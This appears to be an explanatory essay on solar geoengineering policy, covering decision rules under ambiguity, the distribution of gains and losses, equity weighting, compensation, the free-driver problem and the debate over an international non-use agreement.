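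Economists often distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk. Climate policy involves much more ambiguity, because the world has never warmed this fast while people were keeping records. In *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Heal and Millner (2015) describe climate change as an "out-of-sample" problem, with many plausible models and no reliable way to choose among them. *Climate engineering* points out that for geoengineering, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

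Several decision rules need no single set of probabilities. van der Ploeg (2017) lists three in slides on climate policy:

- **Maximin** chooses the option with the best worst case. A gentler version, due to Gilboa and Schmeidler, considers a range of credible probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and minimises the largest shortfall.
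- **Smooth ambiguity aversion** averages over different possible sets of odds but gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones.

In the following table of invented losses, in trillions of dollars, the rules disagree.

| Option | Loss if cooling works | Loss if it fails | Expected cost, 20% chance of failure | Largest regret | Worst expected cost, chance of failure 5–70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
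| No geoengineering | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | **100** |
| Small programme | 70 | 120 | 80 | **40** | 105 |
| Large programme | 30 | 200 | **64** | 100 | 149 |

The large programme has the lowest expected cost, but the small one has the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a choice could cost beyond the best option in hindsight. The small programme costs $40 trillion more than the large one if cooling works, and $20 trillion more than doing nothing if cooling fails. A decision-maker who treats every chance of failure from 5% to 70% as credible, and plans for the worst of them, chooses no geoengineering. If the range stopped at 50%, the same decision-maker would choose the small programme.

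The table assumes that doing nothing always costs $100 trillion, which favours inaction under cautious rules. Suppose warming might instead trigger a disaster that costs $300 trillion without geoengineering, $210 trillion with the small programme and $120 trillion with the large one. The worst cases for the three options are now $300 trillion, $210 trillion and $200 trillion, so the best choice under strict maximin changes from no geoengineering to the large programme. Under minimax regret, the small programme is still best. The choice of which catastrophes to include in the table can therefore largely determine the result of a worst-case rule.

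Under minimax regret, oddly, adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Defenders of expected cost can also argue that declining to name a probability still requires judgement, since someone has to choose the range. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, nevertheless consider expected utility of limited value when the odds are this uncertain. The most informative approach to a decision about geoengineering is probably to apply several rules and see whether one option does reasonably well under all of them. In this example the small programme does, but different losses could easily change the result.

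### What only deployment would reveal

Research before deployment can answer many open questions. Laboratory work can show how particles affect ozone. Small outdoor releases can show whether a plume forms droplets of the right size, and scientists can test climate models against the next large volcanic eruption. Economists can also learn more about damage from warming, which matters just as much to the comparison.

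Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, reports that climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. Research can reduce the part of this disagreement that comes from differences between models, but not the part that comes from natural, chaotic variation in the climate.

Even after deployment, finding out whether a programme has changed a region's rainfall could take decades. Suppose rainfall normally varies by about 10% from year to year, and the programme permanently reduces it by 5%. Someone comparing average rainfall before and after would need about 32 years of data from each period to detect the change with reasonable confidence, or 200 years if the reduction were 2%. After 32 years, a programme that added 0.2°C of cooling each decade would be masking more than 0.6°C of warming, which is above both thresholds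 for termination shock that Tang and Kemp quote (about 0.4°C and 0.6°C).

Better statistical methods would shorten the wait for evidence, but a gradual start would still be an incomplete safeguard. Tang and Kemp add that volcanoes are an imperfect test, because a programme might use different particles and would act on ecosystems that people have already changed. They also note that models aren't designed to predict irrational politics. Waiting for better evidence has risks too, because carbon dioxide keeps accumulating.

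### Who gains and who loses

The best evidence on how cooling would affect inequality between countries comes from Harding, Ricke and colleagues (2020), in *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality*. They took several statistical models of how temperature and rainfall affect economic output, and applied them to simulations in which dimming the sun stabilised or overcooled a world with high emissions. The effect on average world income varied widely between models, but in all of them geoengineering left incomes less unequal between countries than warming did.

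Most poor countries are already hot. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel found that output peaks at 13°C. If it falls symmetrically on either side of that peak, cooling a country from 26°C to 25°C helps it about one and a half times as much as cooling a country from 5°C to 4°C hurts it. The hot country is usually the poorer one, so the income gap narrows.

The result is encouraging because many people expect the technology to harm the poor, but it is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The paper compares average incomes between countries, so it can't show what happens to the poorest people within each one. Inequality between countries can also fall partly because rich countries lose income. The economic models all rely on past weather, so their agreement doesn't test how economies would respond to dimmed sunlight.

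Deaths from heat and cold follow a similar pattern, falling in hot places such as Delhi and rising in cooler ones such as Boston. Russia may have the most to lose. In *Counter-Geoengineering*, de Bolle and Kolemen (2024) cite a projection that climate change will reduce Russia's temperature-related deaths by 89 per 100,000 people by the end of the century, or about 128,000 deaths a year in today's population. A degree of cooling would take away only part of that benefit, but they think Russia could present the additional deaths as an attack on its people.

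### Weighting losses by income

Equity weighting multiplies each gain or loss by a weight that rises as income falls:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

Suppose a cooling programme gives each person in a poor country a benefit worth $100 and costs each person in an equally populous rich country $300. Average incomes are $2,000 and $50,000. Without weights, the programme loses $200 for each pair of people, one from each country. If η is 1, each dollar in the poor country counts 25 times as much, so the $100 gain counts as $2,500 and exceeds the $300 loss. The weighted gain exceeds the loss whenever η is above about 0.34, so even a mild concern for inequality changes the result.

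The usual objection is that no government acts as if it believed in these weights. With an η of 2, a rich country should be willing to give up $600 to provide a poor one with $1, and foreign aid budgets are nowhere near that generous. Defenders can reply, as they do about discounting, that how governments treat foreigners is poor evidence of how they should treat them. The need for consistency limits the choice of η more strongly. Someone who chooses η = 3 to give more weight to catastrophes, and also uses η to measure concern for inequality, should count a dollar in this poor country as 15,625 times as valuable as one in the rich country.

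The weights would also count heavily against geoengineering if it weakened the monsoon and ruined poor farmers while giving rich cities milder summers.

### Compensation

Some critics reject adding up gains and losses across people. They argue that if a programme saves a million farmers from drought and ruins a hundred thousand others, those it ruins have a valid complaint however much the others gain. Economists often use a test that a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. That may be tolerable for many small policies whose winners and losers change each time, but it is much harder to accept for one programme that could harm the same region for a century.

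Actually paying compensation would meet much of the objection, although money can't restore a lost life or an extinct species. Compensation also requires knowing whom the programme has harmed, and the rainfall example shows how difficult that would be. In 2019 Joshua Horton and David Keith proposed that countries wanting geoengineering fund insurance that would pay out automatically whenever rainfall or temperature crossed an agreed threshold, whatever the cause. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the programme had harmed them, but the insurers would also pay for droughts it hadn't caused.

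The objection to uncompensated harm, like the one about consent, also applies to continued emissions. But a farmer who contributed almost nothing to warming and is then harmed by solar geoengineering still has a complaint. At most, the parallel means that the countries responsible for the emissions may owe compensation under either policy.

### The free driver

Cutting emissions suffers from free riding, because each country would like others to pay. Geoengineering has the opposite problem, because it is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling may provide it for everyone, whether or not they want it. Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem and analysed it in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) also treats the low cost as an enormous global public goods problem.

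Higher damage estimates make free driving more likely. By Barrett's test, a country gains from acting alone if the damage it avoids exceeds the whole cost. Smith puts that cost at $18 billion a year for each degree, so a country that loses 1% of its output per degree would gain if its economy were larger than $1.8 trillion. The threshold falls to $360 billion if the loss is 5%, and to $90 billion if it is 20%, which is Bilal and Känzig's estimate for the world as a whole. Few countries with economies of that size could build the aircraft, but many could contribute money to a country that can.

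The harm comes from the gap between the cooling the most eager country wants and the cooling that suits the rest. Suppose five equally important countries prefer 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0°C of cooling. Each loses 1 point for every degree below its preferred level and 3 points for every degree above it.

| Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| 0.2°C | 3.3 |
| 0.5°C | 4.2 |
| 2.0°C, the free driver's choice | 19.5 |

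If any country can add cooling and none can remove it, the world gets 2.0°C of cooling, which is far worse overall than no geoengineering. Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote to solve this. When too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, the best rule is to increase cooling only while more than three-quarters of countries want more. Four of the five countries want some cooling, but only three want more than 0.2°C, so the vote stops at 0.2°C, the amount with the smallest total loss. The rule works in theory, but a country in serious danger would have to accept losing the vote.

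Other countries could also counteract the cooling. De Bolle and Kolemen calculate that Russia could cancel the first years of a moderate programme by letting about 25% of its natural gas leak, since methane is a powerful warming gas. The country wanting cooling could respond by spraying more, with worse side effects. Russia would lose a large part of a valuable export, so it may be more likely to threaten a leak than to cause one. Even so, the possibility gives a free driver a reason to negotiate before starting.

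### The case for a non-use agreement

In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues argue that governments should rule out the technology for three main reasons: nobody can fully know the risks before deployment, the hope of a technical solution weakens the pressure to cut emissions, and no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly. They say that no United Nations body can guarantee fair control, and that the Security Council lacks legitimacy because five countries hold vetoes.

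Biermann and colleagues propose an agreement in which governments would promise not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy systems that others develop, or support the technology as a policy option in international institutions. The agreement would not ban climate research in general. They cite other international restrictions on dangerous technologies as precedents.

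Edward Parson and colleagues opposed the proposal in a 2024 reply and called for continued research and a more open debate. In a 2023 open letter, more than 60 scientists also supported research but stressed that they were not endorsing deployment. They argue in part that governments may one day have to choose between dangerous warming and an untested technology, and would choose better with more evidence. Harding, Belaia and Keith's estimate that research could be worth trillions of dollars supports this view, but their model assumes a single planner who uses the results well, an assumption that Biermann and colleagues doubt.

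A ban also faces the free-driver problem, since the country most desperate for cooling would have the least reason to join or comply. If that country deployed solar geoengineering anyway, the countries that had stopped doing research would be poorly placed to measure the effects or intervene. But Horton and colleagues estimate that only about ten states can build a suitable fleet. If so, an agreement among those states would cover nearly every potential free driver. Persuading ten powerful states would still be very hard, and two resolutions on solar geoengineering have already failed at the UN Environment Assembly, according to Lazard.

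In 2023 Africa's environment ministers called for an international mechanism to ensure that solar geoengineering is not used, although economic models predict that hot, poor places, including many African countries, would gain most from cooling. The ministers may understand these estimates but not trust richer countries to run the programme in Africa's interest, a risk that the income models leave out. Supporters of geoengineering could still reasonably ask whether better information would change the ministers' minds.
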